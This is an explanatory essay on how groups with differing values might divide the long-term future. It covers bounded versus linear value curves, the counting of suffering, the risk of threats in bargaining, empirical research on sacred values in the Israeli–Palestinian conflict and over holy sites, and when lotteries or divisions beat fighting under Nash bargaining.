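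If the unaffected population is too small, other people can change what a group's choices are worth to it. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), suggests that agents with non-additive values may be vulnerable to a new form of manipulation. In a shared universe, for instance, a rival could keep its own people poor and so make an egalitarian group's projects less valuable to that group.

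### Variety

Someone who values diversity may gain from having rivals. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill wrote from joint work with Tarsney, compares a world of many different excellent lives with an equally large world of identical copies of the best of those lives. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but anyone who judges worlds only by each person's welfare should prefer the copies, since every copy is at least as well off as anyone in the varied world.

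On his alternative, an experience adds less value when more experiences like it already exist. A toy version arranges nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Welfare of one type counts towards its own cell and usually towards the neighbouring cells too. A cell with x units of welfare contributes x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows. A world with only one type can fill at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a world with many types can approach 9.

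Suppose one group fills its galaxies with a type that reaches the top two rows, and its rival fills its own with a type that reaches the bottom two. Each half approaches 6 when judged alone, and the two together approach 9, so someone who loves variety would prefer the shared future to a complete victory for either type. The total is less than 6 + 6 because both types reach the middle row. Someone would value a mixture above the sum of its parts only if they valued the contrast itself. For example, if they multiplied total welfare by the number of types, two halves worth 0.5 each would be worth 2 together.

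A group that loves variety can produce it without a rival, however. Suppose there are no effects on neighbouring cells, and a group with all the resources could produce 10 units of welfare of each type. With half the resources it could produce 5 units of each, which would be worth 92% as much. If the rival filled its half with a single type, the future would be worth 93%. If the group then left that type to the rival and spread its resources over the other eight, the future would be worth 95%. So the group does well from an equal division, and its best plan depends on what the rival builds.

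### Values with a ceiling

In the toy model, no amount of welfare can raise the value of the world to 9. Values with such a limit are called bounded. One reason to accept a limit is that linear values can imply that extreme gambles are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia, limited to our solar system, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is better by a factor of about 10¹⁷, using MacAskill's figure of 10²² stars within reach and assuming that the best future makes equally good use of every star. People who find this absurd may conclude that value has an upper bound.

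If the bound on value is low, a tiny share of resources is enough to get close to it. Suppose x good star systems have a value of x/(x + 1), so the bound is 1. One system gets halfway there, nine get 90% of the way, and 99 get 99% of the way. Even if a thousand groups each wanted a whole galaxy, together they would need only one 20-millionth of the galaxies. This is why Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views, as in the Milky Way deal.

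Such groups can also tolerate rivals who produce very little of what they like. If a rival takes every star and uses each in a way the group values at only a trillionth of the best use, the total is still worth as much to the group as ten billion excellent star systems, which is almost at its ceiling. A low cross-value therefore does little harm to a group with a low ceiling, as long as it is positive and the rival produces nothing the group considers bad.

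Whether the ceiling has this effect depends on what it caps. Views that cap the value of the entire universe remain practically linear, because humanity's part of it is so small. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by citing leading cosmological theories, which imply that the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole and that distant civilisations are probably numerous.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, but a high ceiling would also make values practically linear. Say 10²⁴ star systems were needed to get halfway to the ceiling, which is a hundred times as many as are within reach. Half of the reachable systems would then be worth 50.25% as much as all of them.

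A low ceiling on humanity's contribution avoids this, but it can favour the plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have produced either nothing or 10 units of value. Plan A adds 10 units in both cases. Plan B adds 20.1 units if the aliens have produced nothing and 0.1 if they have produced 10. Plan B is better for the universe, because it gives an even chance of 10.1 or 20.1 units in total instead of 10 or 20. But if we apply x/(x + 1) only to what humanity adds, Plan A scores 0.91 on average and Plan B 0.52.

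Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it a major problem for any view that caps humanity's contribution. They could be right that nobody should accept such a view after careful thought, but people may still bargain based on one.

### Capping goods and bads

People with a low ceiling must also decide how to count bad things, such as lives full of suffering. They can cap goods and bads separately, applying one bounded curve to all the goods and another to all the bads, then adding the results. Or they can cap them jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods and applying a single bounded curve to the difference.

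Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bads. With the curve x/(x + 1), and the same curve with a minus sign for bads, the two methods give opposite answers:

| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Joint capping ranks the first future higher on any rising curve, because a net 9 goods is more than 5. Separate capping reverses the order only if the first unit of bad matters more than the step from 5 to 10 goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill state a weaker condition, that the first unit of bad matters more than the step from 9 to 10 goods. That condition makes the first future worth less under separate capping than under joint capping, but it doesn't guarantee that the other future ranks higher. On a nearly straight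 curve, both methods rank the first future higher.

### One bad star system

The choice of method matters much more once a civilisation has settled the whole reachable universe. Suppose it uses all 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of what it produces is bad, which amounts to one star system's worth of bads. If a utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper bound, and bads count symmetrically, these bads get halfway to the lower bound. Even if almost every other star is used perfectly, the future is then worth slightly less than 0.5. If a utopia around one star instead gets 80% of the way to the upper bound, the same bads leave the future worth about 0.2.

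The next table uses x/(x + 1) for goods. Under separate capping, it shows results for bads counted in two ways, either with a matching lower bound or with each additional bad counting as much as the first.

| Star systems' worth of bads, out of 10²² | Separate, with a lower bound | Separate, no lower bound | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
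| 9 | 0.10 | −8 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −98 | 1.00 |

With separate capping, an easily satisfied group still needs very little for itself, but it needs almost everyone else to avoid what it considers bad. Even owning 99% of the universe wouldn't be enough if the owners of the remaining 1% filled a few dozen star systems with misery.

Raising the ceiling would make these small harms less important. But if the ceiling is high enough, the view becomes practically linear, and a common-sense utopia is again worth almost nothing.

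Moorhouse and MacAskill think the version with no lower bound is perhaps the least implausible of the low-ceiling views. If there were a lower bound, adding vast suffering to a future already full of it, and so close to the bound, would hardly make that future worse. A small good could then justify the added suffering, which seems clearly wrong. But without a lower bound, atrocities can permanently reduce how good the future can be, because no amount of later happiness fully compensates for them. MacAskill finds this interesting but probably of little practical importance.

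### Objections to joint capping

Under joint capping, by contrast, a future with many bads can be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a very small change can then determine whether a future is worthless or wonderful. Suppose N units of good exactly balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods would then be exactly as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

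The oddity comes from combining cancellation with a low cap. Total utilitarians also let happiness cancel suffering, but for them one more utopian star system among billions of galaxies makes almost no difference. Joint capping implies that the extra star system matters enormously, even though the million galaxies of bads are still there.

A lower bound also causes trouble if the future is already near it, because joint capping then favours a 50/50 gamble between vastly more suffering and just enough goods to cancel the suffering that exists. Removing the bound, or setting it very low, avoids this but may make extinction look attractive. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, as in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, extinction would be better than a gamble between the two whenever the chance of the worst exceeded about one in 10,000. They note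 that this might not hold if aliens would settle the same galaxies after humanity died out and be even more likely to do something terrible.

These objections appeal to intuition. They show that joint capping has unwelcome consequences, but separate capping has some too. Many people would be surprised that, under separate capping, a single miserable star system could remove half the value of an otherwise perfect universe.

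### Why bargaining brings a risk of threats

Once groups with different values can bargain, some may try to get concessions by threatening to do what others consider terrible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that the deal hasn't made the world worse. But Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whether he gives in or not.

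If threats always succeeded, nobody would need to carry them out. But Bob might refuse, perhaps because he doesn't want to encourage more threats, or because he thinks Alice is bluffing. Alice might then carry out her threat so that she is believed next time. With many groups bargaining over a very long period, even a small risk of this matters. Even if everyone gives in, groups unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources.

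How much value is lost depends on how people weigh bads against goods. Suppose that the future would otherwise be the best feasible one, and that a fraction t of its resources goes into carrying out the worst threats. If a unit of resources can do k times as much harm as good, a linear view gives the future a value of

1 − t(1 + k)

If 1% of resources are used this way, the future is worth 0.98 when bads and goods weigh equally, and −0.01 when bads weigh a hundred times as much. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods, which would make the future worth between 0.89 and 0.95. At ten times the weight, its value would fall below 0.5 only if threats used more than about 4.5% of resources.

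A linear group in a shared universe has less room for losses. If it controls half the resources and gets nothing from its rival's half, the future is worth 0.5 to it before any harm, and any harm lowers that value further.

For groups that cap goods and bads separately, 1% of resources spent on bads is far more than enough to ruin the future. That 1% amounts to 10²⁰ star systems, and a single system can be enough to cancel half the achievable value. If value has a lower bound that matches its upper bound, the goods and bads would both be close to their limits and the future would be worth about zero. If there is no lower bound, the future's value would be hugely negative.

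Laws against threats could help. Many legal systems already punish threats of violence and recognise that people may sign contracts under duress. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups with very different values would necessarily agree on which threats to forbid, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in much depth. Little public research exists, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge of the subject could make threats more likely.

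### The prospects for each type of view

Forethought uses these distinctions to judge whether trade could produce a mostly-great future. It assumes that at least one in a million people come to hold the correct moral view, devote most of their resources to it, and can trade with everyone else. The table gives Forethought's verdict for each type of view that might be correct. The middle column assumes that people use a small but meaningful fraction of all resources to carry out threats.

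| Type of view | With executed threats | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, joint capping, bads not much weightier than goods | Mostly great future likely | Mostly great |
| Low ceiling, joint capping, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Mostly great |
| Low ceiling, separate capping, with a comparable or somewhat lower bound on bads | Unlikely, worth zero at most | Mostly great |
| Low ceiling, separate capping, bads unbounded or with a far lower bound | Unlikely, probably worse than extinction | Mostly great |
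| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely if few uses of resources suit several views | Not mostly great |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Not mostly great |

Views that cap the value of the whole universe, or that cap humanity's contribution at a very high level, belong with the linear ones.

Some steps behind these verdicts are arithmetic. For example, views with a high ceiling are linear in practice, and tiny amounts of bad matter under separate capping with a low ceiling. But the middle column depends on a guess about how often people will carry out threats, and Forethought gives no estimate of that. If carried-out threats used less than one part in 10²² of all resources, the future could still be good even on views with separate capping. The verdict on linear views depends on good hybrid uses being rare, which Forethought argues for but can't establish.

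The optimistic verdict on separate capping also depends on more than the absence of threats, because people can create suffering without threatening anyone. A group might run miserable digital workers because they are useful, or fill planets with wild animals because it loves nature. If these bads add up to even one star system's worth, the future is no longer mostly great on the views in the third and fourth rows.

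Trade could remove many of them. A group with separate capping and half the universe has about 5 × 10²¹ star systems and may need only a hundred for its own goods. It can therefore offer nearly all the rest in exchange for promises to avoid suffering. Many rivals with linear values would find that offer very attractive, but they would have to keep their promises almost everywhere, including where breaking them would be useful and hard to detect.

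## Whether people hold values as all-or-nothing

A group can trade galaxies for promises only if the other side will accept galaxies in return for what it gives up. People refuse to trade some things. Psychologists call a value sacred if its holders won't exchange it for money or other material goods, and they call such an exchange a taboo trade-off. Sacred values can look all-or-nothing from the outside, so they are a natural place to start when asking whether people hold values that way.

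### Adding money to a peace deal

In early laboratory experiments on taboo trade-offs, people tended to react with outrage to scenarios in which they would give up something sacred for a material reward, though they could sometimes accept trading one sacred value for another. Atran and Axelrod point out in *Reframing Sacred Values* that researchers such as Tetlock, Kristel and Elson commonly relied on American college students who had volunteered. The students changed their commitments fairly easily, which led to claims that such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people will compromise if offered enough in return.

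Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested that claim on people with a stake in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but the researchers counted them as moral absolutists only if they ruled out a compromise however much their people would gain from it. 46% of settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54% of students about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and around 80% of refugees about the right of return.

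Each participant then responded to a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third saw only the basic deal, another third saw it with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Here are three of the six deals:

| Participants | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states, with Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
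| Students | Two states, with Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Two states, with Palestinians recognising the Jewish people's right to Israel and refugees settling only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

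Participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, as an economist would expect. The benefit made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition.

The symbolic concession, by contrast, reduced outrage among absolutists in all three groups. It also reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees, though the statistical evidence for the settlers was weaker. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust were 0.52 times as high with the concession. If 30% would otherwise have reacted that way, this would lower the figure to about 18%. The concession didn't make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so they weren't just responding to better prospects of peace.

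In two of the six deals the added benefit was a life free of violence, and absolutists reacted to these deals as they did to the ones offering money. This weakens the objection that the sums were too small to test whether people would compromise, though a billion dollars a year did come to less than $150 for each Israeli at the time. A better objection is that nobody had to turn down real money or real peace, so people could be uncompromising in the survey without giving anything up.

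Atran has since reported similar results from other countries. In a summary on the Library of Social Science website (2018), he lists Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Palestinians and Israelis. A longer passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) adds that the effect also occurs for values that have no religious content at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. This is evidence that the finding isn't peculiar to one conflict, but it comes from the same group of researchers, so it isn't an independent replication.

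### Refusing a price and getting nothing from a part

These experiments measured how people respond to trading one kind of good for another, whereas a value curve shows how much part of a good is worth compared with the whole.

A settler might rank outcomes first by how much land his people keep, and use money only to break ties. He would not sell a hectare at any price, so his ranking of land and money violates continuity. Yet he would rather keep half the land than a third of it, and his values may be linear in land, with half worth half as much to him as the whole. Conversely, the owner of a pair of shoes has close to all-or-nothing values, because one shoe is almost useless to her, but she would sell the pair for a fair price.

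The survey asked settlers whether it was ever permissible for the Jewish people to give up part of the land. This is a question about conduct, and the answer, like an absolute ban on slavery, doesn't settle how much better one outcome is than another. The survey didn't offer settlers gambles between all of the land and none, which would show how the value they place on the land changes with the share they keep.

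Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews which suggest that public refusals can hide this sort of flexibility. In June 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and spokesman for the Palestinian government, said he had no objection in principle to a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, perhaps with minor land swaps, but he wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 first. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men were open to a division but wanted the other side to acknowledge something first.

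Others don't seem flexible at all. *What Sustains Wars*, an overview of research on the will to fight, quotes a 2009 interview by Atran and Axelrod with Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in which he said he would never accept the existence of Israel. We can't infer the shape of his value curve from this, since he might still have preferred a small Palestinian state to no state.

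Surveys about whole agreements are more direct evidence of whether people hold values as all-or-nothing. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated possible peace agreements. Both groups preferred 55 of the 256 potential deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement for everyone, unrestricted access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. So many partial deals would be unlikely to improve on the status quo if most people on either side valued anything short of complete victory at zero.

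But a result for a whole group can hide a minority that rejects every deal. The study also didn't test partial terms, such as freedom of movement for only some people, so it doesn't show how value rises between getting nothing and getting everything on a single issue.

People may also give up part of one sacred thing to protect another. *How Is Existential Threat Related to Intergroup Conflict?* reports that Israelis who worried most about preserving Jewish culture and identity were more willing to surrender historic territory. It suggests they feared Israel could not remain both Jewish and democratic if it kept control of millions of Palestinians in the West Bank. This fits the laboratory finding that people can trade one sacred value for another, and it is encouraging for anyone seeking deals between groups that each have several deep commitments.

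### Disputed holy places

Holy places are a harder case, because dividing one may destroy what people value about it. Hassner (2009), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, compares them to the baby in the judgment of Solomon. Two women claimed the baby and Solomon offered to cut it in two, but half a baby would be worth nothing to either of them. Hassner argues that believers see any attempt to divide a shrine or change its status as sacrilege.

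He also calls such places "non-fungible". Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, explains this by contrasting them with mineral deposits and farmland, which parties to a conflict can exchange, divide or pay compensation for. Perez, in an article for the BESA Center (2024), stresses that each group attaches its own meaning to the same spot and insists on holding its activities there, so a second site of equal size and beauty would not be an acceptable substitute.

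Some religious people feel that sacred ground loses its sacredness if anyone from the other side sets foot on it, according to a 2021 article in the magazine Moment. Their values have the same structure as the view that one enslaved person anywhere makes the whole future worthless.

Hassner's list of failed solutions includes taking turns and putting up barriers between groups. Yet the shrine in Hebron that Jews call the Cave of the Patriarchs and Muslims call the Ibrahimi Mosque has a Muslim side and a Jewish side, and on certain days one community hands over its part to the other. The World (2015) describes Muslim attendants rolling up their prayer mats before a Sabbath connected with the burial of Sarah, so that Jewish worshippers could use the whole building. The tomb lies in a cave beneath the Jewish side, but its entrance is on the Muslim side. The entrance is sealed, and each community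 blames the other.

The dispute over the shrine in Hebron remains unsettled. *Israelis, Palestinians torn over sacred shrine in city of Hebron* (Baudoin-Laarman and Ifrah, 2026) reports that for Issa Amro, a Palestinian, the shrine has become a symbol of Israel's expanding grip on the city. Still, both communities continue to pray in the divided building, which they would have little reason to do if part of a shrine were worth nothing to them. But each side may stay because it would lose its claim to the whole if it left. Israel's power over the city also makes it hard to treat Muslim worshippers' use of their part as acceptance of the terms.

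Elsewhere, sharing depends on fixed rules about who may do what. Dumper reviews a book by Jobani and Perez that sorts ways of governing contested sites into five models. One is the Status Quo at the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, where several Christian denominations use the same building. The others are non-interference, separation, giving one group preference, and closure. Dumper finds the typology useful, but he considers the political analysis superficial and isn't convinced by the models.

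Religious authorities can sometimes change what a site requires. The law forbade fighting at the holiest site in Mecca, but when rebels seized it in 1979, Saudi clerics found legal grounds for using firearms to retake it. Even the location of a holy centre can change, as when Rome replaced Jerusalem for Christians after the Muslim conquest made Jerusalem unsafe for pilgrims. Hassner concludes that attempts at a solution fail when clerics take no part in the discussion. But a very senior cleric in Jerusalem once urged Dumper to keep the clerics out of the negotiations, because he despaired of reaching agreement with his counterparts.

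Sacred land may be easier to divide than shrines. The anthropologist Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that scholars have confused the two. A shrine is a small, constructed place with clear edges, strict rules about who may enter and rituals that are slow to change. Land is large, its borders are vague, and people have to carry on ordinary life there. Believers therefore think of it both as an abstract ideal that must stay whole and as a physical territory that can be divided. Sosis observes that Jews say "Next year in Jerusalem" and never "Next year in West Jerusalem", although few of them visit the eastern part.

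His fieldwork in the Israeli town of Tzfat gives an example of how flexible borders can be. Residents told him that holy people buried there and in nearby Meron protected both towns from terrorism. After a suicide bomber killed nine passengers on a bus at the Meron junction in 2002, he went back to ask about it. The residents replied that the junction was outside the historical borders of Meron.

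Governments have been flexible too. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred governance of the territory to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. This shows that a state can divide land its leaders have called indivisible, though not that the settlers Israel moved out considered the remaining land a good outcome. Sosis also reports an objection from the political scientist Monica Toft, who sees little practical difference between something naturally indivisible and something people have made indivisible, unless such beliefs are easy to change.

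By Sosis's criteria, most of the universe is more like land than a shrine. Distant galaxies are vast, nobody has worshipped in them, and few people have any belief about where one group's share should end. Earth could be an exception, because two groups might each insist on having all of it. If they did, no division of distant galaxies would satisfy both.

A curve that treats all resources as alike wouldn't show such a conflict. A group that wants all of Jerusalem and cares little about anything else needs only a tiny share of the universe, so its curve has a low threshold as long as that share includes the city.

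### How wants grow with wealth

All of this evidence concerns land, money and recognition on Earth. None of these studies measured how participants would value a share of the cosmos, so any claim about that requires more indirect reasoning.

People usually get rapidly diminishing returns from the things they want for themselves. A first home, for example, matters far more than a fifth. Forethought considers values on a cosmic scale very unusual today and expects to find them mostly among altruists. Most people would apparently be content with much less than a galaxy, which suggests that their values are concave, but hardly anyone has had reason to consider what they would do with more.

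One reason Forethought gives for thinking that linear values could become much more common is that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI might be much more likely to adopt them. This is a conjecture, and it is in some tension with Forethought's suspicion that most people today would reject open-ended moral reflection or see their reflective selves as alien. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of thought, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger.

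The other reason is wealth, which shifts spending towards the desires that are slowest to reach diminishing returns. Forethought expects the people who make decisions after the arrival of advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. A simple formula shows how strong the effect could then be. Suppose that a person spends x dollars on ordinary wants and y dollars on an aim with constant returns, such as making more happy copies of herself, and that the result is worth

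ln(x) + y/10,000,000

She spends nothing on the copies until she has $10 million, because until then she gets more from spending each dollar on her ordinary wants. Every dollar after that goes to the copies. With $50 billion, she spends 99.98% of her money on them, though nobody could have detected this aim when she had less than $10 million.

However, spending patterns don't determine the shape of the value curve a person uses to judge gambles. If we also used the formula for gambles, she would give up a secure $1 million for a 1% chance of $50 billion, even if losing would leave her with only $1,000. Few people would accept that gamble. Someone who refused it could still spend her money in exactly the same way, because spending shows only which outcomes a person prefers when there is no risk. So wealth may explain where the last billion galaxies go, even if half of all galaxies are worth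 more than half as much as the whole.

Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. It is even weaker evidence about whether their wants are linear, because billionaires who keep most of their returns may want ever more wealth or may have run out of things to buy.

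Resource-hungry values could also spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present have reason to save more and perhaps to have more children, so their share of wealth and population may grow. This takes time, so it won't matter much if people settle the most important questions early.

None of these processes favours altruism in particular. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If nearly all altruists have linear preferences, this is right only if about one person in ten does. In a population of a million with 1,000 altruists, for example, 100,000 people would have linear preferences, and 1% of them would be altruists, compared with 0.1% of the whole population. If half the population came to have linear preferences, altruists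 would be only twice as common among them as in the whole population.

MacAskill is unsure what he himself would want. He thinks he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences on a cosmic scale if humans, aliens and AI systems broadly converge on the same values, and with preferences closer to today's common sense if hardly anyone converges. If other people are like him, they will be easiest to satisfy in the futures where they disagree most.

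## When dividing the future is worse than fighting or drawing lots

A group will accept a share of the future only if it values that share at least as much as what it expects to get by refusing. If refusing means fighting for everything, the usual argument favours a deal. Tomasik illustrates it with two evenly matched bull seals and a harem of 100 cows. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all 100, so each can expect 50 on average but risks injury. If they split the harem evenly, each gets 50 without being hurt.

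The argument works for any odds if values are linear. A group with a 30% chance of winning the whole universe values that chance as much as a guaranteed 30% of the universe. Tomasik suggests treating each side as if it owned a miniature universe, scaled down to its chance of winning. The sides then gain whatever they save by not fighting. Such deals give more to powerful groups, which Tomasik admits offends our sense of fairness. They also give more to groups that are expected to grow. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small, but Tomasik thinks it could become much stronger, so he wouldn't want it to settle early for minor concessions.

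If fighting wastes no resources, dividing the future may be no better than fighting over it. Tomasik imagines a faction that wants only paperclips and has twice as much power as another that wants only staples. If both have linear values, neither cares whether they split the universe two to one or fight for all of it at two-to-one odds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* claims that compromise can give each side a larger fraction of what it wants than its fraction of the power. That requires some further condition, such as that fighting wastes resources, that the sides want different resources, or that at least one side has concave values.

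### How a convex curve reverses the ranking

In this illustrative example, two groups are evenly matched, and a fight has a 20% chance of ruining everything for both. For now, we assume that neither group values what the other builds. Each has a 40% chance of winning an intact universe (0.5 × 0.8), so fighting is worth 0.40 to each. If they instead agree to toss a coin for everything, and both respect the result, each can expect 0.50. The value of an equal division depends on the value curve.

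| Value curve | Equal division | Contest | Agreed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, v = √s | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Linear, v = s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cubic, v = s³ | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Dividing the future is the best option on the square-root curve and ties with the lottery on the linear curve. On the cubic curve it is the worst of the three options, so each group would rather risk ruining everything than accept half.

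A slight bend in the curve is enough to reverse the ranking. If a share s is worth sᵏ, half the universe is worth less than the contest once k exceeds about 1.32. A more dangerous fight raises that threshold, to k = 2 if the chance of ruin is 50% and to k = 3 if it is 75%. So two groups with cubic curves would prefer fighting to an equal division even if they thought a fight was 70% likely to destroy everything.

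When the odds are unequal, convex values make the weaker side especially reluctant to accept a proportional share. Suppose one group has a 90% chance of winning and the other 10%, the chance of ruin is still 20%, and both value a share s of the universe at s². If they split the universe 90 to 10, the stronger group gets a value of 0.81, which is better than the 0.72 it expects from fighting. The weaker group gets 0.01 from the split and expects 0.08 from fighting. To match that 0.08, the weaker group would need about 28% of the universe, which would leave the stronger group with a value of only 0.51, so no division is at least as good as fighting for both groups.

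Division can still work if only one side has convex values. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where customers dislike risk and the insurer is indifferent to it, yet both gain from the contract. If an evenly matched cubic group and square-root group split the universe 75 to 25, the cubic group values its share at 0.42 and the square-root group values its share at 0.50, both more than the 0.40 each expects from fighting. A group with linear values would value the same quarter at only 0.25, so it would rather fight.

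### Why a low cross-value doesn't favour fighting

So far, each group has placed no value on its rival's half. Suppose now that both have linear values and a cross-value of w. As before, a share s of the universe is then worth

s + (1 − s)w

A costless contest that the group wins with probability s gives it 1 if it wins and w if it loses, so the contest is worth

s × 1 + (1 − s) × w

The two amounts are the same whatever w is. A lower w increases the difference between winning and losing, which is 1 − w, but it doesn't make fighting better than dividing. With even odds and a 20% chance of ruin, the contest is worth four fifths as much as an equal division: 0.40 compared with 0.50 if w is 0, and 0.76 compared with 0.95 if w is 0.9.

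The one exception is a group that finds its rival's galaxies so terrible that w is below −1. For that group, an equal division is worse than extinction, so the chance of ruin counts in favour of the contest.

In all other cases, the classic fragility thesis gives a group with linear values no reason to reject a share of the future equal to its chance of winning. The thesis is that a future optimised for one set of values tends to be nearly worthless to people whose values are slightly different. Forethought accepts something close to this, but still thinks that if mostly-great futures are a narrow target, we are most likely to reach one through trade and compromise between people who only partly agree.

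Fragility does count against a blend. If a group multiplies the scores on five disputed requirements, a blend must score about 0.83 on each to match a contest worth 0.40. Blends can also lose to the contest in the earlier model, where a use is worth less to a group the further it is from the group's ideal, following a bell-shaped curve. A blend halfway between two ideals becomes worse than the contest once the ideals are about 2.7σ apart, where σ measures each group's tolerance. At that distance, an equal division is still worth 0.51.

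A group that would gladly accept half the galaxies might reasonably fight a plan to use all of them for a compromise design, since groups with narrow targets could find that design nearly worthless. This is a drawback of Tomasik's idea of spreading one compromise design through space.

### One draw for everything

The lottery in the first table is worth 0.50 on every value curve because its only possible results are everything, which is worth 1 on every curve, and nothing, which is worth 0. The contest has the same two results at the same relative odds, plus a chance of ruin. So even a group whose all-or-nothing values give it a reason not to split the universe should agree to a lottery rather than fight, however convex its values are, if it trusts the other side to accept the result.

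The groups need a single draw for everything. If they tossed a separate coin for each of the 20 billion galaxies, each group would end up with almost exactly half, which is worth only 0.125 on the cubic curve. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), political scientist James Fearon mentions that Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by drawing lots to allocate construction contracts among their families. Luck evens out over many contracts, so the example shows that lotteries can help rivals share, but not that anyone would stake everything on one draw.

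Bargaining theory treats lotteries as ordinary deals. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational people should expect from a negotiation. We can plot each possible deal as a point, with its worth to one person on the horizontal axis and its worth to the other on the vertical axis. If two deals are possible, so is a lottery between them, and the points for such lotteries fill the straight line between the two deals' points.

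For two groups with cubic curves, the possible divisions form a curve that bends towards (0, 0). It runs from (1, 0), where the first group has everything, through (0.125, 0.125) to (0, 1). Lotteries between the two complete victories lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which passes through (0.5, 0.5). Many of these lotteries are better for both groups than fighting, although no division is.

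To choose among the possible deals, Nash imposes three conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides' positions are symmetrical, they do equally well.
- Taking away deals that the sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Nash also requires that the result not depend on the units in which each side measures value. The only rule that meets all his requirements is to multiply the two sides' gains over having no agreement and choose the deal with the largest product. In the example, having no agreement means fighting, which is worth 0.40 to each side. Two groups with square-root curves should then divide the universe equally, gaining 0.31 each, while two groups with cubic curves should toss a coin, gaining 0.10 each. Nash notes that a fair bargain may leave it to chance who benefits.

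The odds in a fair lottery can differ from the odds of the fight. If a fight between two all-or-nothing groups has a 20% chance of ending in ruin, and otherwise one group wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, the fight is worth 0.64 to the first and 0.16 to the second. An agreement avoids the risk of ruin, which adds 0.20 in total. Nash's rule splits this equally, so the lottery odds are 74 to 26. The stronger group accepts less than 80% because it has more to lose from ruin. Anything that makes having no deal worse for the other side improves a group's terms, which is one reason bargaining can invite threats.

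When values are concave, both sides can do much better than their odds of winning. Tomasik applies the rule to the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, assuming that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and that the only downside of fighting is the risk of losing. Because each side can give up what it cares about least, the ecologists get about 88% of the value of complete victory and the welfarists about 34%.

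Some of the best deals combine a lottery with a division. The cubic group and the square-root group could both accept a 75 to 25 split, but both would do better with a lottery. In it, there is a 61% chance that the cubic group gets 95% of the universe and the square-root group gets the rest, and a 39% chance that the square-root group gets everything. Each group's expected value is then about 0.52, compared with 0.42 for the cubic group and 0.50 for the square-root group under the plain split.

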